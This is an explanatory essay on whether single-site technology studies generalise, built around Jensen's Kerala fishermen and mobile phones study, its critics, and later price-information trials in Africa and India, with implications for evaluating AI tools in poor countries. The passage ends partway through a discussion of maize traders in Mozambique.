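# Can single-site studies of technology adoption predict who benefits from AI?

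## What would it take for one study to tell us about other places?

A single-site study draws its data from one place, organisation or programme. Economists have learned much of what they believe about technology and poverty from such studies. The best known, from 2007, concerns mobile phones among fishermen in Kerala, a state in southern India. Researchers now run similar studies of artificial intelligence (AI) in poor countries, and governments and donors read them for advice on what to buy. Those readers want to know what the same tool will do somewhere else, and to whom, which the researchers did not measure.

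The decisions are already under way. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) urges governments to test, buy and expand AI tools in health care, schooling and farm advice. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million programme, starting in Rwanda, to bring AI to 1,000 African primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028 (Adegoke, 2026, *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*).

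A Rwandan official looking for evidence will soon come across a study from Nairobi, Kenya. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) examined AI Consult, a program that follows a clinician's work during a visit and warns them when it detects a likely mistake. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics, built the tool and studied it with OpenAI. OpenAI reports that across 39,849 visits in 15 clinics, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than those without it. How much should an official in another country rely on that figure?

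### How researchers measure an effect

In an invented example, a ministry wants to know whether an AI service that texts farming advice raises incomes. Comparing farmers who signed up with those who did not would mislead, because people who sign up may already be richer or more ambitious. So the ministry runs a randomised trial. It holds a lottery among 600 farmers, gives the service to the 300 winners and compares the two groups' incomes a year later. Because only chance decided who got the service, any other differences between the groups are due to chance.

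The lottery's winners and losers will still differ a little, since luck may put more of the better farmers among the winners. The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright stress this in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018). Such imbalances would cancel out over many repetitions of the lottery, but they may not do so in the one trial that took place. A larger sample makes a large imbalance less likely.

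When researchers can't run a lottery, they look for what economists call a natural experiment. If phone towers go up district by district, on a timetable unrelated to farm incomes, researchers can compare farmers whose tower has arrived with farmers still waiting. A natural experiment requires more trust than a lottery, because researchers have to argue that the timetable was unrelated to incomes.

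Suppose the farmers without the service earn $100 a month on average and the farmers with it earn $110. The average effect, the mean change that the treatment causes across everyone studied, is $10. Whether $10 is a lot depends on how much incomes vary anyway. If a third of the farmers without the service earn $50, a third $100 and a third $150, the standard deviation (SD), which measures the typical spread, is about $41, and the effect is roughly a quarter of an SD. Measuring effects in SDs lets researchers compare a gain in income with a gain in test scores. But the SD differs from place to place, so where incomes vary twice as much, the same $10 is half as many SDs.

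The effect may also vary from farmer to farmer. If half the farmers read easily and gain $15, while the other half struggle with the messages and gain $5, the average is still $10. Literacy is then a moderator, which is a feature of people or places that changes the size or sign of an effect.

### Internal and external validity

A study has internal validity if it is right about the effect on the people it studied. External validity is how much we can learn from its result about other people, places, times or versions of the treatment. Assigning the treatment by a well-run lottery does much to ensure internal validity but does nothing for external validity.

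Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021), in *External Validity*, write a study's estimate as the true effect in the population of interest plus four errors. Two of these threaten internal validity, because the treated and untreated may have differed from the start and may respond differently to the treatment. Random assignment removes both on average, but it doesn't remove the other two. People inside the sample may respond differently from people outside it, and the treatment or outcome that the researchers measured may not be the one that matters. Findley and colleagues see no reason to assume in advance that these remaining errors are smaller, so a flawless trial in an unusual place can mislead as badly as a crude comparison in the right place. In a random sample of more than 1,000 articles from 12 social science journals, they found that about 65% touched on external validity, but very few discussed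 it in a dedicated passage.

The same article separates two tasks that people often confuse. A researcher who uses some of Penda's clinics to draw conclusions about all of them is generalising from a sample to the population it came from. The Rwandan official has the harder job of using a result from one population to predict the effect in a different, unstudied one, since no clinic in Rwanda had any chance of entering the Nairobi study. This is called transport, and the people for whom the official must decide are the target population.

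### Six ways a new setting can differ

One difference between sites is who works there. A tool that catches mistakes has more to catch where clinicians have less training, but those clinicians may find it harder to tell a good warning from a bad one. So it is unclear whether the tool would help them more or less than it would help better-trained clinicians.

Where people use AI affects how much they benefit, separately from who they are. A correct diagnosis, for example, helps only if the pharmacy stocks the drug. The World Bank notes that AI works best with reliable infrastructure, strong institutions and data in local languages, which developing countries often lack. It also notes that a tool trained in high-income countries may give advice that conflicts with local norms.

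Results may also depend on who runs the programme. Penda built AI Consult for its own clinics, whereas a ministry would have to deliver a tool through public clinics whose staff never asked for it. The economist Jean Drèze, drawing on long experience in India, told Deaton and Cartwright that when a well-funded foreign agency arrives to administer a treatment, a good deal happens besides the treatment. Researchers may therefore credit a tool with effects that are partly due to the people who introduced it.

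AI systems change quickly. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Gipiškis et al., 2026) advises readers to treat a single study as evidence about one configuration, meaning one model, one task and one group of users, and not about AI in general.

The year can matter even if the tool stays the same. *Knowledge Decays* (Munger, 2019) uses the term "temporal validity" for the problem of applying a finding to a later period, and argues that this could be a large source of error because the things under study change fast. With AI, the comparison group changes too. According to the World Bank, middle-income countries supplied half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch, so people "without" a tool in a later trial may have a good chatbot on their phones.

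Finally, a technology's effects can depend on how many people adopt it. Deaton and Cartwright imagine a trial in which a new way of using fertiliser raises cocoa yields, and with them the incomes of the few farmers who try it. If every cocoa farmer adopts the method, the extra cocoa pushes the price down. Buyers don't want much more cocoa when it gets cheaper, so the price falls by a larger percentage than the harvest grows. If the harvest rises 10% and the price falls 20%, for example, farmers' takings drop by 12%. A national programme would therefore make farmers poorer, even though the trial correctly measured the gains for the farmers in it. Economists use the term general equilibrium effects, or market-wide effects, for changes in prices, wages and competition that appear only when many people adopt a technology.

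Several of these differences usually occur together. The outcome being measured can also differ, even within one country. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Shows No Benefit Over Standard Care* (Pkhakadze, September 2026) reported that a trial of this kind of tool in Kenyan primary care had found no benefit. That need not contradict the Nairobi figure of 16%, because clinicians can make fewer mistakes without their patients recovering any better. But an official who took fewer errors to mean healthier patients would be making an unsupported inference even within Kenya.

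### Why "who benefits" is harder than "does it work on average"

A randomised trial can estimate the average effect however the effect varies between individuals, because the difference between the two groups' means equals the mean of the individual effects. Deaton and Cartwright point out that this equality does not hold for the median, percentiles or spread of those effects.

The farmer example shows why. Without the service, a third of the farmers earn $50, a third $100 and a third $150. Suppose that with it a third earn $60, a third $110 and a third $160. Perhaps everyone gained $10. But the service could also have raised the $50 farmers to $110 and the $150 farmers to $160 while lowering the $100 farmers to $60, so that a third of the farmers lost 40% of their income. The average gain is $10 in both cases, and the ministry would collect the same figures, because it never sees the same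 farmer both with and without the service.

Researchers can learn somewhat more by recording a moderator, such as wealth or schooling, before the lottery and measuring the average effect within each group. But estimating the difference in effects between two equal halves of a sample as precisely as the overall average effect takes about four times as many people. Gipiškis and co-authors therefore ask researchers to name their subgroups in advance and calculate whether the sample is large enough for the comparison.

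A trial large enough to show who benefits at its own site may still not show who would benefit elsewhere. For example, different farmers might benefit in two hypothetical districts, even if each had equal numbers of poorer and better-off farmers and both had the same advice service.

| | Poorer farmers | Better-off farmers | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| District A | +$24 | −$4 | +$10 |
| District B | −$4 | +$24 | +$10 |

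In District A, the better-off farmers already paid a human adviser and did slightly worse with the AI service, while the poorer farmers got advice for the first time and benefited. In District B, the service recommends fertiliser, which only the better-off can buy with cash. Poorer farmers borrow to buy it and lose a little on the loan. A minister in B who knew only the average effect in A would predict B's average exactly, but if the minister also knew that the service helped the poor in A, they would get who gains and who loses in B backwards. The effect varies with wealth in both districts, but access to credit determines whether richer or poorer farmers gain, and nobody in District A had a reason to record it.

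Some people who lose out are never in the sample. A survey of District A's farmers will miss the income lost by the adviser they stop paying. It will also miss losses to a trader whose margin shrinks, or to growers in the next valley who sell into the same market and face a lower price. Economists call an effect on people who did not receive the treatment a spillover. Deaton and Cartwright argue that spillovers follow logically from any treatment that changes how much people buy, sell or work, although in a small trial they may be too slight to notice. A trial can therefore show how gains and losses are distributed only among the people its designers thought to include.

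### Two views of a good result from the wrong place

On one view, the best guide available is a result from a lottery, or from a convincing substitute for one, even when it comes from abroad. Esther Duflo and Michael Kremer, two pioneers of trials in development economics, wrote in 2008 that credible evaluations can offer "reliable guidance" to governments in other countries. Mary Ann Bates and Rachel Glennerster defend a more careful version in *The Generalizability Puzzle* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2017), arguing that patterns of human behaviour carry over to new places better than particular programmes do. They draw on their work at J-PAL, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that runs and promotes randomised trials. In rural India, a gift of lentils persuaded parents to finish their children's vaccinations. Lentils may matter little to parents elsewhere,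 but people in many countries put off preventive care and respond strongly to small changes in its price.

Their leading case comes from Rwanda. In 2013 its government asked about a Kenyan trial in which pupils watched a ten-minute video and saw figures on the higher rates of HIV among older men. Teenage pregnancies involving older men fell by more than 60%. J-PAL's team asked why the programme might have worked and checked whether those conditions held in Rwanda, rather than copying it or running a new trial. In the Kenyan district 28% of men aged 25 to 29 had HIV, against 1.7% in Rwanda. A two-week survey then found that most Rwandan girls already knew that older men carried the higher risk, and that many pupils greatly overestimated the risk from men of any age, so accurate figures might have made them less careful. J-PAL advised against the campaign.

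Deaton and Cartwright start from the opposite presumption. A cause works only in company, they argue: a television left on burns a house down only if there is also faulty wiring or something to catch fire. They call these companions support factors, which are moderators by another name, and write the outcome for person *i* as

Yᵢ = θ(wᵢ)Tᵢ + other causes,

where Tᵢ is 1 for a treated person and 0 for anyone else, wᵢ lists the person's support factors, and θ turns that list into the size of the effect. The average effect is the mean of θ(wᵢ) over the people in the trial. Two populations share it only if that mean is the same in both, and support factors are just the sort of thing that varies from place to place. Worse, the new place may need a different list. The lottery spares researchers from knowing any of this while they estimate the effect, and the ignorance costs them as soon as they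 want to use the estimate elsewhere. Deaton and Cartwright are, in their words, "not against RCTs, only magical thinking about them". They accept that cash payments to families who send their children to school have worked in many countries, and they can say why: people like money, most do not object to schooling, and there were schools within reach.

In *Context Matters for Size*, Pritchett and Sandefur (2013) use studies of class size and private schooling to argue that a flawed estimate from the country in question can at present guide policy better than a rigorous one from elsewhere. Bates and Glennerster reply that this approach discards useful evidence, and that local data and foreign trials serve different purposes.

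Both camps want to know why a result arose, but they disagree about what to do when nobody is sure. Bates and Glennerster concede that they lack good evidence on exactly how the Kenyan programme achieved so much. Even so, they used their best guess to draw up a list of things to check. Deaton and Cartwright's argument implies that such a list is only as good as the theory behind it. They borrow Bertrand Russell's example of a chicken that learns from long experience to expect food from the farmer every morning, until he wrings her neck at Christmas. Checking each day that he had come at the usual hour would not have warned her. In Rwanda, though, an incomplete theory and two weeks of questions were enough to find a serious reason not to copy the best available trial.

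## What did the study of Kerala's fishermen show, and what did later researchers dispute?

The economist Robert Jensen reported in *The Digital Provide* (2007) that mobile phones had evened out sardine prices along the coast of northern Kerala, ended waste and left both fishermen and consumers better off. Researchers who visited in 2012 asked what other conditions these changes had depended on. Another researcher, who visited in 2014, concluded that the changes had never happened.

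### Where to land the sardines

Shortly before 8 a.m. on 14 January 1997, eleven fishermen at Badagara beach found no buyers and dumped their catch in the sea. At Chombala and Quilandi, both within 15 kilometres of Badagara, 27 buyers were about to go home without fish, although sardines there sold for nearly 10 rupees (28 US cents) a kilogram. The average boat that day carried 381 kg, and fuel for the trip cost about 205 rupees. Jensen estimated that a boat that landed at Badagara gave up as much as 3,400 rupees, or $94.

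Price dispersion is the difference in the price of the same good across markets at the same time. Arbitrage, moving goods from markets where they are cheap to markets where they are expensive, shrinks that difference. The extra fish lowers the price in the expensive market, and the smaller supply raises it in the cheap one. In theory, people keep doing this until prices differ by no more than the cost of transport, a condition called the Law of One Price.

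Before phones, almost no one on this coast practised arbitrage. The beach markets opened at 5 a.m. and closed at 8, so a loaded boat could reach only one of them. Storing fish overnight cost too much, and bad roads discouraged traders from moving it by land. Fishermen at sea also couldn't find out the prices at other beaches.

Jensen built a simple model of the fisherman's choice. Two towns each have a fishing ground, which on any day is equally likely to be rich or poor. A fisherman knows only his own catch, x. A big catch suggests that his ground is rich and that fish will be cheap at home. Let q be the probability that his ground is rich, g the price gap per kilogram when one ground is rich and the other poor, and t the cost of the trip. If he tries the other town without information, he gains gx when his ground is rich and the other poor, which has probability q/2. He loses gx in the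 opposite case, with probability (1 − q)/2. If both grounds are alike, he gains nothing. The trip therefore pays only if

(q − ½)gx > t.

With a phone he can check prices first and go only when they make the trip worthwhile, so his expected gain is (q/2)(gx − t) a day, before the cost of the phone.

If q is 0.6, the gap is 5 rupees, and the catch and fuel cost are the same as on that January morning, a fisherman who goes without information would earn about 190 rupees on average. That is less than the 205 rupees he would spend on fuel, so he stays at home. With a phone he would gain about 510 rupees a day. The gain grows with the catch, so the model predicts that the fishermen with the biggest catches will buy phones first.

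### How Jensen measured the effect

Phone companies built their towers along the Kerala coast in stages, which gave Jensen a natural experiment. Service reached the area around Kozhikode in January 1997, Kannur in July 1998 and Kasaragod in May 2000. The towers stood near the shore and their signal reached about 25 km, covering much of the sardine grounds.

Jensen's team had begun its survey in September 1996, before any of this. Every Tuesday until May 2001, interviewers questioned 300 fishing units (each a boat, or several boats working one net), with ten large and ten small units chosen at random from each of 15 beach markets. They asked how much the crew had caught that morning, where and when it had sold the fish, at what price and cost, and whether it used a mobile phone. Most boats had a phone within months of getting a signal, and adoption eventually levelled off at 60–75%, when fewer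 than 5% of the general population owned a phone.

The fishermen kept fishing in the same waters but changed where they sold their catch. Before phone service arrived, almost every boat sold in its home market. Once a region had service, 30–40% of its boats sold elsewhere on a typical day. The table shows the average gap between the highest and lowest prices among the five markets in each region, in rupees per kilogram.

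| Region | No phones | Phones in Kozhikode | Phones in Kannur too | Phones in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kozhikode | 7.60 | 1.86 | 1.32 | 1.22 |
| Kannur | 8.19 | 7.30 | 1.79 | 1.57 |
| Kasaragod | 8.24 | 7.27 | 7.60 | 2.56 |

In each region the gap fell sharply when phones arrived there and changed little when they arrived in a neighboring region. Kozhikode's gap fell by 5.74 rupees when it got phones, while Kannur's fell by 0.89 over the same period without them. Jensen attributes the difference, about 4.8 rupees, to the phones. This assumes that the gaps in both regions would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

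After phones arrived, the share of boats unable to sell their catch fell from 5–8% to zero. Before phones, more than half of all pairs of markets within a region had prices that differed by more than the cost of fuel to travel between them. Afterwards, only 3–8% of pairs did.

Jensen also checked whether the boats' new routes could account for the change in prices. Using data from before phones arrived, he estimated how the price on a beach responded to the quantity of fish landed there. He then used that estimate to predict later prices from where the boats were now landing their fish. The predicted price gap fell by 4.4 rupees and the actual gap by 5.0, so arbitrage alone could explain most of the change.

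### Who gained, by Jensen's account

The average boat's profit rose by 133 rupees a day, which Jensen puts at 8% in one passage and 9% in another. The price fishermen received for the fish they sold fell by about 5%, but they earned more because they sold 23 kg more a day, mostly fish they would once have thrown away. Consumers paid just under 4% less for sardines.

The larger boats bought most of the phones, as the model predicted. Boats with phones gained 184 rupees a day, and boats without them gained 97. The gain for boats without phones was a spillover, because boats with phones took their fish elsewhere when the local catch was large, which left room in the home market. Jensen called this a "digital provide", in contrast to the "digital divide" between people who have technology and people who do not.

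The evidence that phones connected the markets is very strong, but the evidence on who gained, and how much, is suggestive. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many repetitions of a study, it would contain the true value 95% of the time. Jensen's margins of error imply an interval of roughly 4.5 to 5.5 rupees for the average fall in the price gap. The interval for the rise in the average boat's profit is about 15 to 250 rupees a day, and the interval for the change in the shop price just includes zero.

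Jensen also describes losses that the averages do not show. When a town's boats caught little, they used to sell it at a high price, but boats arriving from richer fishing grounds now pushed that price down. Shoppers who waited for very cheap days no longer got them. The typical consumer's gain was worth only about 0.6% of monthly spending, and Jensen measured it in 15 inland towns that were wealthier than most in the region. He recorded profit per boat, which does not show how owners, crews and lenders divided it.

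*Market Integration, Demand, and the Growth of Firms* (Jensen and Miller, 2018), a later study co-written by the same economist, looked at Kerala's boat builders. As fishermen learned more about builders in other places, the better builders grew and the worse ones went out of business. Boats improved and became cheaper for their quality. The original survey covered fishermen, so it could not have recorded what the failed builders lost.

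### Why fishermen could act on a price

For *On the Importance of Price Information to Fishers and to Economists*, Srinivasan and Burrell (2015) spent three months in Kerala in 2012 studying how the fish trade worked. They held 80 formal interviews with boat owners, crews, auctioneers, wholesalers, street vendors and people from cooperatives and unions. Their northern site was Chaliyam, one of the markets Jensen had surveyed. They accept that phones reduced price dispersion, and people in the trade told them that boats did use phones to choose where to land, but they disagree with Jensen about why boats were able to choose.

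Historically, a boat owner in Kerala often borrowed from a merchant, who then took the catch at a price he set himself. A fisherman in that position gains nothing by learning that prices are higher at another beach. From the 1980s, fishermen's cooperatives offered loans and hired auctioneers to get better prices. A federation sponsored by the state government did the same, and men who had worked in the Middle East invested their savings in boats.

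By 2012, the owners of the largest boats in Chaliyam were deliberately borrowing from lenders on several nearby beaches. These boats, called ring-seine units, surrounded a shoal with a huge net, carried a crew of 45 to 50, and cost 6 to 7.5 million rupees each (over $100,000). Each lender auctioned the catch on his own beach for a commission, so the owners could sell their fish at whichever of these beaches had the best price.

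The short distances between landing places in the north also helped. Srinivasan and Burrell (2013), in *Understanding diverse uses of mobile phones and definitions of welfare*, contrast this with southern Kerala, where year-round landing places were farther apart and each boat owed money to a single investor. Fishermen there had less freedom to sell elsewhere, even with a phone.

In Srinivasan and Burrell's account, the phone's effect depends on whether boats have nearby landing places and several lenders. Jensen could not have detected this, because he compared three northern regions with one another. If boats in all three had similar lenders, phones would have had similar effects in all three, whether or not the lenders mattered. But Srinivasan and Burrell did not measure the effect of landing places or lenders either. Boats, surf and fish also differ between north and south, and they give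 no figures for southern prices before and after phones. Their explanation is plausible, but testing it would take price records like Jensen's from a coast where boats had only one lender.

Srinivasan and Burrell directly contradict Jensen on two points. Jensen wrote that fishermen reported no obligation to sell to a lender, and that fishermen, buyers and charities all denied that anyone fixed prices. Srinivasan and Burrell found both practices in Chaliyam. Two crew members gave them a local word, *chavittal*, for buyers joining together to force the price down.

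However, interviews in 2012 cannot establish what people were doing in 1997. Lenders may have tightened their terms after 1997, or Jensen's interviewers may have missed arrangements that fishermen preferred not to discuss. His sales records limit how common tied credit can have been, because about a third of boats began selling away from home as soon as they had a signal, which a strict obligation to a local lender would have prevented. The records are weaker evidence about price-fixing, which Jensen admits he could not test directly.

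Srinivasan and Burrell also found that knowing prices mattered most to the better-off. A ring-seine unit could send up to four carrier boats ashore, each holding four to six tons. With all four full, a difference of one rupee per kilogram was worth at least 16,000 rupees. A small boat with a crew of four or five brought back 400 to 500 kg on average, so the same difference was worth only 400 to 500 rupees. The tired crew usually preferred to sell at their home beach. One owner of such boats had sold elsewhere only five or six times in a year, and only because the fish had been nearer to another beach. Small vendors bought at the same beach every day whatever the price.

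These people used phones for other purposes, such as making sure an auctioneer was waiting, telling relatives where the fish were, or calling for help at sea. By 2012 a handset cost as little as 700 rupees, against about 5,000 in Jensen's time, and no boat left without one. Srinivasan and Burrell therefore asked who could make money from what they learned on a phone, rather than who gained from owning one. Their findings do not contradict Jensen's figures, which also show unequal gains, with phone users gaining nearly twice as much as non-users. But his word "fishermen" covers both the owner of a large boat and a hired hand on it.

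### Steyn's case against the study

Jacques Steyn (2016), in *A Critique of the Claims About Mobile Phones and Kerala Fisherman*, rejects the result altogether. In 2014 he visited 14 landing places on the northern and southern coasts, talked to more than 100 people and found no evidence that fishermen used phones to compare prices. He calls the story a myth that "must be buried and forgotten".

Several of Steyn's criticisms concern Jensen's data, and the main ones misread the paper. Steyn writes that Jensen's evidence of phone use came from four newspaper articles, but Jensen's figures come from his weekly survey, and the articles are press examples cited in a footnote. Steyn also writes that boats sold away from home in only five of the 15 markets. He took this from a sentence about the period when only Kozhikode had phones. Once Kannur and Kasaragod had service, 36% and 30% of their boats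 sold elsewhere too. Jensen's best evidence that phones caused the change is that these boats had not done so earlier. Steyn also dismisses the gains of boats without phones as conjecture, although Jensen estimated them from those boats' reported profits.

Steyn's criticism of the survey question is stronger. The survey recorded whether a fisherman used a mobile phone, but not whether he used it to compare prices or to call his wife. This weakens Jensen's comparison of users with non-users. It matters little for price dispersion, which Jensen studied by comparing regions before and after the signal arrived, not by asking people about their phones.

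Steyn also accuses Jensen of mistaking correlation for causation, and suggests that fishermen may have bought phones because the fish trade was improving. He lists other possible causes of higher fish prices, including smaller families, new industry, money sent home by migrants and the spread of landlines. But Jensen found that prices on different beaches moved closer together, not that they rose. Slow statewide changes cannot easily explain why this happened suddenly in three regions, on three different dates, each time just after a phone signal arrived. Jensen also spent several pages on other explanations, such as more boats, different catches and richer customers. He concedes that he cannot rule out some other change that happened to reach each region along with the phones, but Steyn lists no such change.

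Steyn adds that if every boat rushed to the beach with the highest price, that beach would be swamped and even more fish would go to waste. This would be a danger if boats set out on a rumour, but according to Jensen, fishermen called several buyers, chose one and agreed a price while still at sea. A falling price at the most expensive beach is also how arbitrage brings prices together.

Steyn's most interesting objection is that fishermen were not free to choose where to land. He cites a 1980 state law on the movement of boats, subsidised fuel that an owner could buy only at the boat's home port, and lenders who expected boats to return. The law is weak support, since Steyn admits he is unsure whether the clause he quotes covers landing at another port or only changing the port of registration. It was also in force throughout Jensen's survey, when boats did land elsewhere. The fuel and the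 loans are real obstacles, and they fit much of what Srinivasan and Burrell heard. But some of Steyn's clearest evidence comes from Vizhinjam in the far south, where fishermen from a beach 8 km away could not sell their fish. This is a good reason to doubt that phones would have the same effect in southern Kerala, but it does not cast doubt on Jensen's records from the north.

Like the 2012 interviews, Steyn's visits in 2014 came too late to show what fishermen did before 2001. Jensen had noted in 2007 that better roads were shifting arbitrage from boats to traders with vehicles. A visitor in 2014 might therefore see few boats going from beach to beach even if Jensen had been right.

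Steyn's remaining charge is that people stretched a finding from 15 beaches to the whole developing world. He is largely right, though more about Jensen's readers than about Jensen. David Souter (2017) reaches a similar view more calmly in *Whatever happened to the price of fish?*. He finds Jensen's analysis convincing for the data it covers but too dependent on its setting to support what others have built on it. Jensen did warn that gains would probably be smaller for goods that don't spoil as quickly as fish, and that bad roads could make arbitrage too expensive. He then weakened the warning by writing that similar gains were "likely to be found elsewhere", reasoning that producers in many countries were choosing to use phones for marketing.

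### From a paper to a policy

The story spread quickly. *The Economist* retold it in 2007, including the eleven fishermen and the 27 buyers, in an article reposted in NextBillion's *To Do With the Price of Fish*. International reports on technology and development regularly cited it, often beside a study of grain markets in Niger. Souter notes that in 2016, 15 years after Jensen's survey ended, the World Bank's *World Development Report* cited him first for the claim that phones help farmers and fishermen get better prices. Burrell and Oreglia (2015), in *The myth of market price information*, call the idea that market price information benefits people at every income level "a kind of myth", which they say aid agencies have helped to spread.

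Companies and donors set up services that text market prices to farmers, such as Esoko, Nokia Life and Reuters Market Light. Srinivasan and Burrell believe that Jensen's paper encouraged this at least in part, and they object that such services treat a price as useful on its own. In Jensen's account, the fishermen also had a buyer who had promised over the phone to take the fish, and in Srinivasan and Burrell's, they had an auctioneer waiting who had invested in the boat. A farmer who receives a text about prices in a distant town still has to find a buyer and a way to get there, so the text is a different treatment from the one Jensen studied. Jensen himself remarked that government and charity projects offering information to farmers were often less successful, and he suggested that private companies might be better at finding opportunities.

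Others used the study to argue that phones would remove middlemen. The World Economic Forum's 2008–2009 report on information technology stated that Jensen's work showed phones reducing the role of middlemen, but he had not found this. The buyers his fishermen called were wholesalers and retailers, and most of the traders had also bought phones. In Chaliyam, boats almost always called their auctioneer, and the cooperatives had hired auctioneers to protect fishermen from the merchants who used to set the price.

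## Did mobile phones help producers in other markets?

Jenny Aker (2010) found that new phone towers in Niger narrowed the gaps between grain prices in different markets by 10–16%, a result that *From phone access to food markets* (Cariolle and Carroll, 2026) includes in its review of the evidence. Narrower gaps mean that goods are going where people want them most, so the market has become more efficient. Aker measured the prices that shoppers paid, so her study doesn't show whether producers earned more, although reports often cite it beside Jensen's, and together the two seem to show that phones make poor producers better off. Researchers in Africa and India have often found different answers to the questions of whether phones make markets more efficient and whether they raise producers' earnings.

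### Niger: narrower gaps, the same average price

In *Mobile Phone Coverage and Producer Markets* (2015), Aker and Marcel Fafchamps studied the prices farmers received for millet, sorghum and cowpea, a bean that most farmers there grow to sell. They used monthly data from 37 markets between 1999 and 2008. Phone service reached these markets at different dates from 2001, so they could compare pairs of markets that both had a signal with pairs that did not yet.

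In Niger, mobile phones belonged mostly to traders. In 2006, about 31% of traders used one for business, while fewer than 5% of farm households owned one. The nearest weekly market was typically an hour and a half away, and farmers sold to whichever traders were there because carrying the crop home was costly.

Aker and Fafchamps model a trader who must choose one market each morning without knowing how much farmers have brought to it. In a simplified version, four traders each have 10,000 francs to spend at either market A, where farmers have brought 300 kg, or market B, where they have brought 100 kg. Without phones, two traders go to each market, and they pay 67 francs a kilogram at A and 200 at B. If the traders can phone ahead, three go to A and one to B, and the price is 100 francs in both places. Farmers as a whole still receive 40,000 francs, but those at A receive 10,000 more than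 before and those at B receive 10,000 less.

The actual effect was much smaller. Phones narrowed the gaps in cowpea prices between markets by 6% and had no effect on the gaps in millet or sorghum prices. Aker and Fafchamps attribute the difference to storage. People can store millet when its price is low, which limits price gaps between markets even without phones. Storing cowpea is riskier because insects destroy about a quarter of it.

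Average farm prices did not rise for any of the three crops, and traders' margins did not shrink. Cowpea farmers' prices did vary about 23% less over the year. In Kerala, Jensen's fishermen earned more by wasting less fish, not by getting better prices, although Aker and Fafchamps contrast their own result with Kerala's by writing that phones raised producers' prices there. Farmers who can store unsold grain have much less waste to avoid.

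Few villages had a signal before 2008, so the market records could have missed a benefit that came later. But in a 2009 survey of 1,038 farm households, 30% of which owned phones, phone owners sold in no more markets than other farmers and got higher prices only for peanuts. Aker and Ksoll ran a better test in Niger, a lottery that gave households more access to phones and the skills to use them. People in the treated villages planted a wider range of crops, especially cash crops that women grow, but they were no more likely to sell those crops and got no better price at the farm gate.

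### India: one text service, two results

Reuters Market Light, founded in 2006, sold Indian farmers daily texts with crop prices, weather forecasts and advice for about 80 rupees ($2) a month. On 22 September 2010 the Indian government banned bulk text messages nationwide because it feared riots over a court ruling on a disputed religious site. For 12 days the company kept collecting prices but could not send them. Calls and personal texts still worked, so farmers lost the price service but could still use their phones.

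*Is IT Enough?* (Parker, Ramdas and Savva, 2016) used the ban as a natural experiment covering 159 crops. During the ban, price gaps widened by 12% in areas with many subscribers, relative to areas with few, and they narrowed again when the texts resumed. Unusually high or low prices also took 18% longer to return to normal. The ban was unrelated to crop prices, and the researchers saw no such change on the same dates in 2009, so this is strong evidence that the messages brought prices closer together.

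Fafchamps and Bart Minten had tested the same service in a randomised trial, published in 2012, that gave it to farmers in some villages in the state of Maharashtra for a year. According to Parker and colleagues, the farmers said they used the messages, but the researchers found no effect on their incomes. Aker and Fafchamps report that the trial also showed no effect on the prices farmers received.

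Both results can be right. Parker and colleagues calculated that a subscriber would get 6.5% more at the best market on his list within 100 miles, judging by the previous day's prices, than at his nearest market, but would travel about 20 miles farther. They did not know where subscribers actually sold, and the 6.5% does not subtract the cost of the trip. Perhaps that cost kept most small farmers from travelling farther, while a few people with large loads moved enough produce to even out prices. The trial would also have missed any benefit that subscribers and non-subscribers shared by selling in the same markets.

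In another Indian trial, Mitra, Mookherjee, Torero and Visaria (2018) gave wholesale price information to potato farmers who sold to middlemen. *Asymmetric Information and Bargaining* (Álvarez Pereira, Schinaia and colleagues, 2025) reports that they found no significant average effect on what the farmers were paid. A farmer who cannot sell in the wholesale market gains little from knowing its price, unless the middleman fears losing him to another buyer.

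The India Tobacco Company, which buys soybeans, put internet kiosks in rural Madhya Pradesh that showed farmers local and wholesale prices. It also offered to buy from them directly at a price agreed in advance. Parker and colleagues cite Goyal (2010), who found that soybean prices rose by 1.9%. Because farmers got the price information and a new buyer at the same time, the increase cannot be credited to information alone.

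### Where farmers could bargain

Farmers who never leave their village can still use price information to bargain with traders. Hildebrandt, Nyarko and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Price Information, Inter-Village Networks, and “Bargaining Spillovers”* with about 1,000 farmers in the northern Volta region of Ghana. From 2011 to 2013, they sent weekly texts with local and city prices to randomly chosen farmers. In their draft, they reported a lasting rise in the prices these farmers received, and gains for some farmers who got no texts. They suggested that traders who had faced better-informed farmers in one village also offered more in others.

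The claims are more modest in the version published in 2023. Yam farmers who got the texts received 9% more in the first year. The indirect effects on other farmers may have been mixed in the second year. The texts did not raise the prices of other crops in the area. Farmers usually haggle over yams but haggle less over the other crops, which they sell in differently organised markets.

Álvarez Pereira and colleagues ran a similar trial with 1,988 cashew growers in 290 villages in Guinea-Bissau. Cashews keep for months, and most growers sell at the farm gate in one or two deals a year, so any effect on prices was unlikely to come from reducing spoilage or reaching better markets. The researchers sent growers weekly texts and voice messages with prices and sales advice. The voice messages helped growers who could not read. The messages made no clear difference to prices in 2020, but in 2021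 growers who got them received prices 2% higher. These growers were more likely to report bargaining a buyer up from his first offer, and they relied less on buyers for price information. Growers with larger plots gained more.

The benefit seems to have spread here too. Each additional grower who received messages raised the average price within 5 km by about 1%, including in villages that got no messages. If the benefit did spread, comparing the two groups understates the effect, because the comparison group also gained. But Álvarez Pereira and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than their main result.

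### Where traders kept the gain

The result from Mozambique is the hardest to reconcile with the one from Kerala. *Mobile Phones and Mozambique Farmers* (Zant, 2018) used weekly maize prices from 15 markets between 1997 and 2009 and household surveys from 2002 to 2008. As phone service spread, the prices farmers received fell and traders' margins rose by 14–22%.

Zant starts from the profit that a trader expects to make on each kilogram:

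profit = market price − farm price − cost of trading.

Suppose maize sells for 10 in town, and it costs a trader 3 to find a farmer, collect the maize and bring it to town. If many traders compete, none can pay farmers less than 7 for long without losing the maize to a rival. If phones cut the trader's cost to 2, competition raises the farm price to 8. But suppose only one trader visits the village, and he pays 5. When his cost falls to 2, his profit rises from 2 to 3, and he has no reason to share the gain with farmers. If he can also phone around to find out who has maize and will sell cheaply, he may pay only 4.

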